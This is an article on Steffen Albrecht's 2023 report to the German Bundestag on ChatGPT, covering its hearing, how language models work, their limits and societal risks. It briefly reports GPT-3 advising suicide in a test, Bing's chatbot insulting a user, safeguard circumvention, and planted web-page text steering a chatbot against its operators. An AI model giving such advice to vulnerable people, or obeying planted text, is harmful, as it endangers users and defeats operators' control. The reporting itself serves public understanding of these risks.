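# Steffen Albrecht's 2023 report to the German Bundestag on ChatGPT and language models

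## The author, the commission and the parliamentary hearing of 2023

*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing") is a study that Steffen Albrecht wrote for the German federal parliament, the Bundestag. It appeared on 21 April 2023 as background paper number 26 of the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), where Albrecht was a researcher. The study covers ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and language models, the kind of system it runs on. Developers train these computer models on large amounts of text so that they can continue or answer text. In ninety pages, Albrecht explains the technology, discusses possible uses in companies, medicine, journalism, law and public administration, devotes a separate chapter to education and research,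 and closes with open questions for politics and science.

Parliament had reason to hurry, as a million people had signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, and by 2 February 2023 news reports put the number of active users at 100 million a month. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. Albrecht opens the background paper with a list of texts that had already appeared under the chatbot's name, including opinion columns, at least three journal articles, a Christmas sermon, an episode of *South Park* and speeches in the European Parliament and several German state parliaments. The list also includes an example from the Bundestag, the federal government's answer to a written question from Nicole Gohlke, a member for Die Linke. It became known only afterwards that the answer drew on ChatGPT.

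### Albrecht and the Office of Technology Assessment

Albrecht had been writing for TAB since at least 2015. TAB's publication list names Albrecht as co-author of reports on synthetic biology (2015), digital media in education (2016), online citizen participation in parliamentary work (2017), the genetic testing of embryos before implantation (2019) and human genome editing (2021). TAB's newsletter (TAB, 2020) also named Albrecht on a project about algorithms in digital media and their influence on public opinion, and on another about digital technology for people with disabilities. *Reflexionsspiele* (Albrecht, 2010), a study of nine political discussions on the internet, is very probably an earlier work by the same person, since the name and subject both fit. It compares those discussions with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's model of democracy as reasoned public debate, and began as a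 dissertation at the Hamburg University of Technology. Albrecht had therefore worked on public communication and education before ChatGPT arrived, but had not written for TAB about how language models are built.

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely benefits, risks and side effects, done to inform public decisions. Albrecht (2024), in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, an essay on what chatbots mean for scholarship, calls it a reflexive practice, in which researchers use scientific methods to examine how science and engineering affect society. Engineers, social scientists and environmental researchers all contribute, as do people outside science whom a technology affects. Albrecht says the work demands the attitude of an "honest broker", a phrase borrowed from the American political scientist Roger Pielke for someone who looks at opportunities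 and risks with as little prejudice as possible and sides with no party. Albrecht expects this impartiality to counter hype, inflated expectations and attempts by one side to claim a technology for its own purposes.

According to TAB's *About us*, the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, first proposed an assessment office for the Bundestag in 1973, a year after the US Congress created one. The parties argued over its form until November 1989, when the governing majority decided to give the task to a scientific institution outside parliament. In August 1990, the contract went to the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, a forerunner of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) has run TAB ever since.

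TAB is small, with ten researchers and a yearly budget of about 2.6 million euros, part of which pays for outside expert reports, according to KIT's press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). KIT issued the release because of a vote on 21 June 2023, exactly two months after the ChatGPT paper came out. The Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment (the research committee), which steers TAB, decided unanimously to leave the office with KIT until 31 August 2028. The committee has since changed its name, which no longer includes "education", and the contract is still running.

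Two rules protect TAB's position as a broker. Its staff take no instructions from KIT or from parliament in their work for the Bundestag. The parliamentary groups choose the topics and accept the finished reports by consensus, through a standing group of rapporteurs with one member from each party. This consensus gives government and opposition a common set of facts to argue from, but a report that has to satisfy both the Left and the far-right AfD can hardly go far in its recommendations to parliament.

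### Ten weeks from commission to publication

The research committee commissioned the study on 10 February 2023. According to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023), the committee wanted to examine the technical, social and ethical effects of ChatGPT and comparable models, with a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training. This focus followed from TAB's existing project monitoring artificial intelligence in education, which the new study became part of. The committee planned from the outset to discuss the results publicly with experts in April.

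Albrecht stopped gathering information on 24 March, six weeks after the report was commissioned, and added later material only in exceptional cases. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 14 March. The commission concerned the free version, so Albrecht focused on it and covered GPT-4 where possible, though OpenAI had published no technical details about GPT-4.

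TAB normally commissions outside specialists to write expert opinions on the central questions of a project, and it describes cooperation with them as a core part of its work. It then holds workshops in the Bundestag to discuss interim results. TAB had no time to commission outside reports for the ChatGPT study. Albrecht relied mainly on a literature search, attended several events on ChatGPT, and held two online workshops with other practitioners of technology assessment. The first, with staff of ITAS, took place on 1 February, nine days before the formal commission, so TAB evidently expected the request. The second, on 15 March, brought in colleagues from EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices.

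Researchers had published little on ChatGPT by then, except on technical questions, so Albrecht drew on social networks and online media far more than TAB usually does. He likens this to crowdsourcing, since quickly collecting a great deal of knowledge, experience and critical questions took priority over established scientific evidence.

This made the report quicker to produce and broader in scope. Parliament had a survey of the field less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when a full TAB project would barely have started. Press reports also covered developments that formal studies would have covered too late for an April hearing. Albrecht could report, for instance, that a science fiction publisher was overwhelmed with submitted manuscripts and that an online forum for programmers had written new moderation rules to cope with the mass of posts.

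As a result, the report's evidence was of very uneven quality. Albrecht quotes three journalists to show that ChatGPT differs from earlier chatbots, and bases a caveat about the term "language model" on a remark that the linguist Emily Bender made in an online talk a week before the cut-off. Such material can show that something happens, but it is a poor guide to how often, because people write about what strikes them. Colleagues at TAB and its partner institutes helped with the research and the text, but there was no independent expert opinion against which to check the draft. There are also small signs of haste, such as the introduction directing readers to chapter 6 for the closing questions, which are in chapter 7.

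Because of this method, a good part of the background paper reports what others were saying in early 2023. Albrecht usually marks this, for example by introducing a set of risks as ones "currently" under discussion. Albrecht also makes claims of his own. One of the firmest is that people can use systems like ChatGPT responsibly only where they can judge the quality of the results, or where factual accuracy matters less.

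Albrecht also chose to raise questions more than to recommend measures, which departs from TAB's aim of identifying parliament's options for action. The introduction justifies this by noting that the technology was new and developing quickly. The 2024 essay likewise explains that, at so early a stage, an overview from as many perspectives as possible seemed more useful than a list of options. The final chapter, "Weiterführende Fragen" (further questions), covers regulation, technical development, public participation and research policy. The caution was reasonable, since a recommendation based on press reports and a few weeks' experience would have been easy to challenge. But lawmakers were already dealing with a draft European law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, and some of them must have hoped for more guidance.

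### The hearing of 26 April 2023

TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) presents Albrecht's report as the basis for the research committee's debate. Members had little time to absorb the report, because the committee published it on a Friday and met the following Wednesday. Parliamentary television broadcast the session live.

The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023), the agenda of that session, lists seven invited experts:

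- Steffen Albrecht, TAB
- Dirk Engling, Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers
- Kristian Kersting, Technical University of Darmstadt
- Tina Klüwer, KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association
- Rasmus Rothe, KI Bundesverband
- Judith Simon, University of Hamburg
- Doris Weßels, Kiel University of Applied Sciences

ChatGPT was the first item on the agenda, ahead of motions on road haulage and endometriosis. The agenda lists who was invited but not what they said, so it does not show what Albrecht told the members that morning. Albrecht certainly contributed the background paper, and TAB confirms on its events page that the discussion took it as its starting point.

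The industry association was the only organisation with two places, and its representatives' written statements differ from the paper mostly in the concerns they raise. Klüwer (2023), in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, feared that Germany would be left behind. Klüwer argued that American and Chinese corporations owned nearly all the infrastructure, and that everyone else only built applications on it, under the owners' rules. Microsoft had put several billion dollars into OpenAI, while Aleph Alpha, the German developer of language models, had raised just under 30 million euros. According to a survey by the trade association Bitkom, only nine percent of German companies used artificial intelligence in 2022, and the share considering it had fallen from 30 to 25 percent within a year. Klüwer thought Europe could still catch up, but not for much longer, and should invest in its own models.

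Albrecht had noticed the same concentration of power, but his worry in the background paper was that public research keeps losing importance while a few private companies have the money and hardware to build large models. On that view, a European champion would solve only part of the problem, since it too would be a private company. Klüwer's investment figures are still informative, and they fit the paper's table of eleven large models, only one of which comes from a German firm. Klüwer's economic forecast is less reliable. Citing Goldman Sachs, Klüwer writes that generative AI will raise world output by seven percent every year, but the bank had projected a total gain of about that size over ten years.

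Rothe, a co-founder of the AI company Merantix, was blunter in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*. Rothe told the committee that firms which failed to adopt the technology would fall behind and eventually be overtaken by innovative rivals. Rothe also argued that overly strict rules would drive development out of Europe, and that failing to build and use AI at scale would be like having turned down computers or the internet. Rothe accepted that data protection, security and ethics needed attention in the long run, but wanted restraint in regulation in the short run. Klüwer was more specific, calling for rules for risky applications, clearer liability and transparency requirements, but firmly opposing any regulation of the algorithms themselves. The background paper also warns against hindering innovation, but Albrecht regards cross-border legislation such as the AI Act as especially suitable and does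 not suggest a waiting period.

The sharpest disagreement is about disinformation. Klüwer held that false content from a machine does no more harm than false content from a person, that the danger comes from criminals rather than models, and that the public should learn to recognise deception. The first claim is plausible for a single text, but Albrecht reports a risk that large volumes of deliberately harmful text could undermine trust in public debate as the place where democratic opinion forms, even if no single text is worse than what a human propagandist would write. He also reports the view that better media literacy, essentially Klüwer's remedy, had so far not proved effective enough.

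Hardly anyone disputed that the chatbot made factual errors. Klüwer wrote that ChatGPT is no "fact machine" and warned of hallucination, in which a model makes a plausible statement that its data do not support. Albrecht likewise wrote that such systems often produce factually wrong information. Both expected language models to help with inclusion by making it cheaper to translate texts or put them into plain language. The industry was optimistic because it hoped users would handle the errors sensibly, but Albrecht's rule about responsible use would have ruled out some of the work for which companies wanted the technology.

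Parliament returned to the subject within a month. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023) shows that the Committee on Digital Affairs scheduled its own hearing on generative AI for 24 May and invited Rothe and Weßels again. In a later statement to the Bundestag, Weßels complained that responsibility for the technology was scattered across the political system, which slowed every reaction to it, and called for a new cross-ministry unit to monitor generative AI continuously and steer its development.

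## How the paper explains language models and their limits

Chatbots have existed since the 1960s. Most followed fixed rules or looked up answers in a store of knowledge, but Albrecht explains that ChatGPT instead generates text from one large model of how people use words. The second chapter of the background paper describes how such a model works, and the third describes what it can and cannot do.

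### How a model turns text into more text

The model is an artificial neural network, a kind of program that goes back to research in the 1940s and takes loose inspiration from the brain. It consists of many small mathematical functions, called nodes, arranged in layers. Each node receives numbers from the layer before it and passes a result to the next. Albrecht leaves out the formula, but for a typical node with three inputs it is short:

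output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

The x values are the incoming numbers, and f is a simple function that the developers choose. The weights w and the constant b are parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

When a user types a question, the system splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers. These numbers pass through all the layers, which produce a single new token. The system adds this token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers can set how much chance affects the choice of each token, which is one reason the same question can produce different answers.

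Older networks for language processed text in sequence. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, which processes a whole sentence or paragraph at once. Its attention mechanism can connect words that are far apart. In the sentence "The bank that the children had reached by boat was muddy", for example, "boat" and "muddy" can both influence the numbers that represent "bank", so that the model treats it as a riverbank. Graphics processors carry out many calculations in parallel, and a transformer uses much of the capacity that a sequential network would leave idle. Developers could therefore train much larger models on much more text.

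GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 220 billion words at Albrecht's conversion rate of about 3,000 English words to 4,096 tokens. The summary of the background paper gives the same figures for the model behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI had published them for GPT-3, and ChatGPT ran on a later family of models called GPT-3.5. Chapter 2 makes this distinction correctly, but Albrecht's 2024 essay repeats the summary's error and assigns the figures to GPT-3.5 by name. For ChatGPT, the figures are best read as an indication of scale.

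### Two rounds of training

In pre-training, the first round of training, the model learns to continue a text as a person might. Albrecht compares this with the autocomplete function on a smartphone. Developers can use enormous quantities of data because nobody has to label it beforehand. OpenAI used digitised books, Wikipedia articles, a filtered collection of web pages, and other pages that people had linked to in online forums such as Reddit.

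Albrecht stresses that all these sources counted as equal in principle and that nobody ranked any of them as reliable or correct. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI trained on the collections it considered better, including Wikipedia, more often than their size alone would have justified. This weighting matters little for the errors discussed below, because OpenAI did not mark individual statements as true or false, and a false sentence on a web page shaped the parameters in the same way as a true one.

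The second round is fine-tuning with human feedback. People wrote sample answers to typical inputs, then compared and rated several of the system's answers. OpenAI used these ratings to build an additional model of human preferences, which guided the chatbot's further training. Albrecht thinks this step is easy to underestimate. GPT-3 had been around for more than two years without attracting comparable attention, and one of ChatGPT's developers attributed much of the improvement to the conversation data.

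Fine-tuning was also a safety measure. According to the developers, the chatbot was supposed to ask when an input was unclear, make clear that it was an AI system, and refuse certain tasks. It was also not supposed to assume a false identity or claim abilities it lacked. OpenAI also built a separate moderation model, partly with the help of badly paid workers in Kenya, to check the chatbot's output for hate speech and glorification of violence. Users still found ways around the safeguards in both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

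After training, the parameters stay fixed until the company releases an update. ChatGPT therefore did not learn from its users in real time, although OpenAI reserved the right to use their conversations for later versions.

### What the training cost in energy

Albrecht puts the electricity needed to train GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh), about as much as 400 average German households use in a year. A footnote shows how uncertain this is. One research group had arrived at only about 189 MWh, while the computer scientist Hans Uszkoreit named 1,404 MWh in a talk in January 2023. The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest, and it would have been better to show the range in the main text. The estimates for other models vary widely too:

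| Model | Developer | Parameters | Electricity for training (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 1,066 | 380 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 433 | 30 |
| GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion | 456 | about 40 |

A model's number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to its energy use. GLaM has almost seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needed about a third of the electricity, thanks to better hardware and software and a design that links several smaller networks. BLOOM, a public research model developed by about 1,000 volunteers, is almost the same size as GPT-3. It used a third of the electricity GPT-3 did and caused about a twentieth of the emissions, so its power supply was also much cleaner.

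These figures cover only training. Albrecht found no reliable data on the energy needed to run ChatGPT for its millions of users, only a journalist's estimate that running it cost millions of dollars a month.

### Parrots or emerging abilities

Researchers disagreed about what a language model does when it responds sensibly to a task, and Albrecht presents both positions without choosing between them. Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to statistical patterns in the training text, with no reference to meaning. Others attributed the ability to interpret a task to the models' size, and expected even larger models to develop further abilities. The dispute is about whether a system can become very good at predicting text without forming some representation of what the text is about.

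The background paper contains evidence both for and against the view that language models only repeat patterns from their training material. Albrecht notes that the quality of an answer hardly depends on whether the input resembles that material, which is difficult to explain if that view is right. The third chapter adds that a plain instruction in everyday language is often enough to get the system to do what the user wants. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 also did better in 24 of 26 other languages than its predecessor did in English. On the other hand, some abilities get worse as models get larger. One study found that, before fine-tuning, models with more parameters gave truthful answers less often, perhaps because they reproduce common misconceptions more faithfully.

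Albrecht agrees with Bender on one point, writing that the systems cannot understand, in the human sense, what they answer or whether it is correct.

### The limits Albrecht listed

Long conversations were the most conspicuous problem in early 2023. The journalist Kevin Roose questioned the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing about its feelings and wishes. Its answers included talk of destructive acts, insults and finally a declaration of love for him. Albrecht explains that each answer builds on everything written before it, so small deviations from the intended behaviour can add up over many turns, and that Roose had also steered the conversation with manipulative questions. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and later raised the limit to 15.

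ChatGPT also made mistakes in arithmetic and logic. When asked whether 10 kilograms of iron or of feathers weigh more, it chose the iron. Several studies found that it made errors when calculating with large numbers and deriving solutions, and in all of them it presented wrong answers as if they were correct. Albrecht finds this unsurprising because the model had learned mainly from text. OpenAI soon released an update to improve ChatGPT's mathematics, but Albrecht could not check whether it had helped.

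Hallucination is the limit with the widest consequences, because the invented statements sound plausible and can even include references to literature that does not exist. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to the word because it makes the behaviour look like an illness, when it follows from the models' design. Developers built ChatGPT to give an answer, and since it has no model of knowledge, it produces something linguistically plausible. Correcting this behaviour therefore requires a different design rather than a repair. Albrecht suggests "Fabulieren" (telling tales) as an alternative term.

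Further limits come from the training data. They ended in September 2021 for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the models contained nothing about later events. Most of the text was English, so results in other languages were weaker. The data can also contain bias against certain groups. Albrecht also reports a concern that a system built from past patterns has a conservative effect and may lead users to overlook new ways of thinking.

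Finally, the models are opaque. Experts know how they are built, but cannot explain scientifically why a model gives a particular answer or predict its next one. Albrecht gives the example of certain rare strings of characters that caused ChatGPT to insult the user or write nonsense. The researchers who discovered this could only guess that the strings had got into the training data by accident. Such errors are hard to find in advance and, without a theory of how the models work, hard to correct.

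### Three claims in the light of 2026

Some of these limits applied to ChatGPT as it was at the time. The claims about language models in general can now be tested against recent results in mathematics.

#### That models cannot form abstractions

Albrecht reports the view of the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors that language models process huge amounts of text but cannot derive general laws about the things the text describes. The background paper is inconsistent on this point, since a few pages earlier Albrecht says transformers capture "certain abstract relations", such as the sense of an ambiguous word. By 2024, Albrecht wrote only of "difficulties" with abstraction.

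Mathematics is a hard test for the claim because a proof has to establish a general statement, which examples alone can't do. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the solution under the direction of the company's mathematicians. This took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which Scientific American explains as sometimes predicting an infinite speed. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

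Two objections concern how much credit the machines deserve. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on the problem. He alleges that OpenAI took it up after learning of the method he was using with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. The second objection is that the proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reported that the proof qualifies for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

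The claim about abstraction still fails despite both objections. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that the blow-up also occurs without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) outlines their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They first constructed an approximate solution numerically, then proved rigorously that an exact solution exists close to it. Specialists had expected this to be one of the approaches that would work, so it may owe a good deal to human ideas.

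In a third, more telling result, Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has far-reaching consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians are still working out its strategy. After a first look, Tao reports that it seems to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a highly abstract body of theory connecting number theory with other branches of mathematics.

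A system that produces such a proof can work with abstractions, whatever happens inside it. ChatGPT did fail on the iron and feathers example in early 2023, but Chomsky's claim was about language models in general, and that claim was wrong. No proof can settle whether the systems understand their proofs in the human sense.

#### That invented answers need new approaches

Bergstrom argued that more time and effort in development would not solve the problem, though new approaches in AI research might. Albrecht reports this view without endorsing it. He then lists remedies that were already under discussion. Developers could add formally structured knowledge to the training data, let a model query databases while it answers, or have people rate whether its answers are true.

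The mathematical results give Bergstrom some support, because Lean, rather than the language model, ensures that the proofs are correct. The model may make any number of false starts, but Lean rejects an invented step, however convincing it sounds. Albrecht anticipated this when he remarked that invented answers do little harm in programming because errors in code are comparatively easy to detect.

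But few fields have anything like Lean. No program can certify a biography, a medical recommendation or a summary of a court case the way Lean certifies a proof, and a checked proof doesn't show how often the same model would produce made-up facts about a living person. Searching a database helps only if the database is right and the model's output matches it. The claim therefore remains open for most of what people ask a chatbot. Bergstrom also left it rather vague, since a language model with an external checker could count as a new approach or as more engineering on the old one.

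#### That further enlargement looks questionable

Albrecht himself, citing Bender and her co-authors, wrote that enlarging the models up to the technical or financial limit appeared questionable because the known weaknesses persisted. He thought the expected progress would not justify the considerable resources.

The sentence is both a forecast and a value judgement. Its forecast of what large models would achieve was much too pessimistic. In 2023, Albrecht was still discussing whether a chatbot could do arithmetic. According to Smithsonian Magazine, AI had solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and disproved the Jacobian conjecture before OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes.

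It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from making models larger. OpenAI stopped publishing the size of its models with GPT-4, and even in 2023 performance did not depend on the number of parameters alone. The background paper's table includes DeepMind's Chinchilla, which performed better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. Albrecht noted that performance depends on data and computing power as well as size, and that nobody understood in detail how these interact, but the warning against enlargement does not separate the three.

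Companies now also spend heavily on running models after training. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, OpenAI used 880,000 agent-hours on a single problem, or about a century of work for one agent. The background paper's energy estimates do not include this kind of use. The worry about resources therefore remains, and a famous theorem does not show that the expense is justified for everyday purposes.

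### The trends Albrecht named

Albrecht was cautious about predictions, noting that the technology had surprised even experts. But he identified three trends at the end of the third chapter, and all of them continued.

The report discusses multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound or other data as well as text. This is possible because a transformer works with numbers, and developers can turn a picture into numbers just as they can a sentence. GPT-4 had recently explained the joke in an image and written the code for a website from a sketch. Google's PaLM-E went further, combining language with sensor data to give instructions to a robot. Within a year, Albrecht reported that newer chatbots worked with speech and images.

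The paper also covers the connection of language models to other software. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, a day before the study's cut-off date, and Albrecht still managed to include them. One plugin let ChatGPT pass a question to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation and knowledge service, and put the result into words. Another let it send emails as well as write them. This was the most perceptive part of the chapter, because it showed that a system need not share the weaknesses of the model it uses. For example, a chatbot that cannot multiply reliably can use a calculator. The agents and proof checkers of 2026 follow the same principle, with far more freedom to act.

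The third trend was towards smaller and more efficient models. Researchers were compressing existing models and looking for designs that achieve the same performance with fewer parameters. Someone had already run a reduced version of Meta's LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Models that run on an ordinary laptop or phone have since become common. Albrecht also mentioned networks that more closely resemble biological ones, with most nodes inactive most of the time, but considered them far from ready for use, partly because they would need new hardware.

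## Risks to society and the questions of regulation, from 2023 to today

Albrecht holds that one can weigh the opportunities of language models against their risks only for a particular use. A chatbot that drafts job advertisements and one that counsels people in a crisis may run on the same model, but a bad answer does far more harm in the second case. He therefore works through scenarios in the fourth chapter of the background paper, including a therapy chatbot, an automated newsroom, office software and a chatbot at a public authority. This approach works less well for harms that build up across many trivial uses, as several of the risks below do.

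### Automation bias

In early 2023, most mental-health chatbots followed fixed rules or had been trained for this one purpose. They helped patients in behavioural therapy with exercises and tracked symptoms, but anyone could also use the freely available apps in place of a therapist. Albrecht passes on the arguments that chatbots can reach people who live far from any practice, and that people who have felt stigmatised by doctors may find it easier to confide in a machine. In one study, a language model drafted replies for an online self-help community. People checked the drafts before sending them, and the recipients found them empathetic.

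In one case, however, GPT-3 advised suicide. The exchange came from a company's test with an invented patient, although the background paper's wording suggests real users. Either way, Albrecht is right that the model chooses its words by probability, so nobody can control exactly what a vulnerable person will read.

Such answers are more dangerous because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically and act on them. Earlier research had found this bias especially where users cannot see how a result was produced. Albrecht expects ChatGPT's fluent language and worldwide fame to strengthen the bias, which he thinks could worsen many of the technology's other harms.

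Albrecht's rule that users must be able to judge the results would exclude an app for patients to use on their own, since someone in a mental crisis is badly placed to judge its advice. It would allow a system that only suggests wording to a trained therapist. But a human check protects patients only as long as the person checking expects mistakes, and automation bias weakens this safeguard because a tired therapist may approve suggestions without much thought.

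Albrecht's more basic objection is that presenting therapy chatbots as an answer to the shortage of therapy places, as people often do, starts from the technology. Anyone who started from the illnesses would ask why they are becoming more common, and might find that technology is one source of the stress.

### Cheap text, public trust and cyberattacks

Some news organisations have published automated reports since 2010, using structured data such as sports results. Language models can also write from unstructured material, but the early results were poor. From November 2022 the website CNET ran AI-written articles on personal finance without labelling them. Most contained errors or plagiarised other journalists, and the editors stopped running them after other media reported on the practice.

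In 2021 a team at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tried to have GPT-3 write information boxes on climate change. The texts contained so many invented claims that the team found it easier and faster to research and write the boxes themselves than to check GPT-3's versions. This was one team's experience with an early model, and later models may do much better. But automation still saves a newsroom time only if checking a text takes less time than writing it, and the checker has to verify the correct claims as well as the false ones.

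People who spread disinformation do not need to check what a language model writes. Albrecht cites researchers who expect language models to make disinformation campaigns both cheaper and more effective. In an experiment on Facebook, users could hardly tell ChatGPT's posts from human ones. Albrecht calls the experiment ethically questionable because the users did not know about it.

The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, feared that people could lose trust in public debate, in democratic processes and in their own judgement. Albrecht argues that this can happen even if nobody intends harm. Readers could once judge a text partly by its form, because careless sources often wrote carelessly. If every text is fluent, readers have to examine the content, and few will do that with large volumes of text. In an example from a footnote, Google's chatbot Bard told a user that Google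 had shut it down, several online media reported this obvious nonsense, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then passed it on to users as news. The argument is plausible, but the background paper has no measurements of trust before and after ChatGPT.

Text that is easy to generate also helps attackers. Albrecht lists more effective phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, among the risks under discussion in 2023, and mentions that a chatbot could help plan cyberattacks. ÖAW's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a briefing by the Austrian Academy of Sciences for the Austrian parliament, went further, describing malicious code in thousands of slightly different versions and attempted fraud tailored to millions of individual citizens.

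Albrecht also notes the security worries that arose when unknown people put Meta's LLaMA on the internet in early 2023, since anyone could then adapt a powerful model to any purpose. A footnote describes how an attacker can plant manipulated text on a web page to make a chatbot that reads it behave in ways its operators do not want.

### Bias and unequal treatment

Albrecht describes several points at which bias, a distorted representation of certain groups or categories, can enter a language model. It can come from the training data. OpenAI used links posted by Reddit users to help choose its training pages, and researchers found prejudice about gender, religion and ethnicity in certain groups on that forum. Developers who filter out text that looks undesirable may also remove the ways in which marginalised groups speak. Tests can contribute too, because a model that represents other varieties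 of a language well scores lower on a test built on the standard one.

Developers can reduce stereotypes with additional measures, and one study found later versions of ChatGPT less prone to them. Albrecht considers it hardly possible to clean the training data, because this would take too much work and implied prejudice is difficult to recognise. It is also hard to find the cause of a bias afterwards. Researchers asked ChatGPT the questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website, and concluded that its answers were environmentally friendly and left-liberal. It was unclear whether this came from the training data or from fine-tuning with human feedback.

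The consequences are most serious when an authority acts on the output. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him when the error was discovered. The software was not a chatbot, but the case shows that people can be arrested because a system handles their language badly.

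Albrecht also points out that citizens should be able to understand an official decision and that the same input should lead to the same result. Language models do not guarantee this. Regulation and competent specialists make sure that cars work reliably, even though most drivers do not understand them. Albrecht wants the same for a chatbot that prepares tax returns, and perhaps one day checks them.

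To test a system for bias against an ethnic group, developers need to know who belongs to that group, but European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 EU law amending the AI Act, eases this conflict. It extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Office work

Microsoft and Google had already announced AI assistants for their office software when the background paper appeared. Microsoft's assistant was meant to take minutes, assign tasks and write progress reports from the morning's meetings and emails. Albrecht reports that language models, unlike earlier waves of automation, could affect highly qualified people such as programmers, lawyers, analysts and journalists. Observers worried more that growing competition and stress would worsen working conditions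 than that people would lose their jobs.

Albrecht passes on the forecast that work would change, in some industries profoundly, but that machines would not displace it. The reasons were that IBM's Watson system had fallen short of many expectations, that companies would have to pay for both the technology and staff training, and that programmers and journalists do much besides producing code and text.

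Whether such changes harm employees, and which ones, depends on the ethical and regulatory criteria companies follow when they develop and use the systems. Albrecht also points to health care and education, which are already short of staff and would find it especially hard to train people. If hospitals and schools introduced the systems anyway, the quality of their work could suffer, harming patients and pupils.

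The line between changed and displaced work is less clear than the forecast suggests. The debate of 2023 was mostly about whether machines would take over jobs that people already had. But a firm whose staff get more done with AI can keep everyone and recruit fewer beginners, which changes the work of its employees and leaves fewer jobs for people starting out.

### Concentration and the cost of use

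Five companies had developed the 24 best-known generative AI models, according to a survey that Albrecht cites. The high cost of training favours firms that already dominate other markets. Once these firms offer a chatbot, they can use the data they collect from it to improve the next version. Microsoft invested about a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and another ten billion in January 2023. In return, OpenAI committed to using Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft secured a large share of any profits, up to a hundred times its investment. Albrecht compares the danger of researchers becoming dependent on a few AI companies with their dependence on a few large academic publishers.

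Regulation can make such concentration worse. In the transcript of the Bundestag digital committee's hearing in May 2023, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the law professor Philipp Hacker argued that part of the cost of complying with the AI Act is the same for every company, which makes it easy for Google and Microsoft to bear but hard for small European firms. He warned that Europe might end up tailoring the market to those two companies. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, complained at the same hearing that his industry was spending its creative energy on compliance. Andrulis had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Hacker's point about fixed costs holds regardless of who makes it.

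Albrecht also expected chatbots to become more expensive to use, unless technical progress lowered the cost of running the models. Answering a query with a chatbot cost up to ten times as much as a conventional web search, so providers might reserve the chatbot for some queries or some customers. People with less money would then fall behind.

That exception has occurred, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply since 2023. The worry about inequality remains, because someone competing with users of the newest models gains little from cheap access to an old one.

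### Personal data, copyright and data labelling

The sixth chapter covers questions that apply to every use of chatbots. Training data from the internet can include personal information. Albrecht writes that after training, nobody can readily check which data a model contains, or correct or delete them. The information is stored across billions of parameters, with no entry that someone could look up and erase. European data protection law nevertheless gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected and, under certain conditions, deleted. Researchers had also shown that they could sometimes reconstruct training data from a finished model.

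The central copyright provision is § 44b of the German copyright act, which implements an EU-wide exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. It allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for such analysis, but they must delete the copies when they no longer need them. Rights holders can opt out, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. Albrecht, following the lawyer Thomas Hoeren, thought it unclear whether training language models meets these conditions. Newspaper publishers said it does not.

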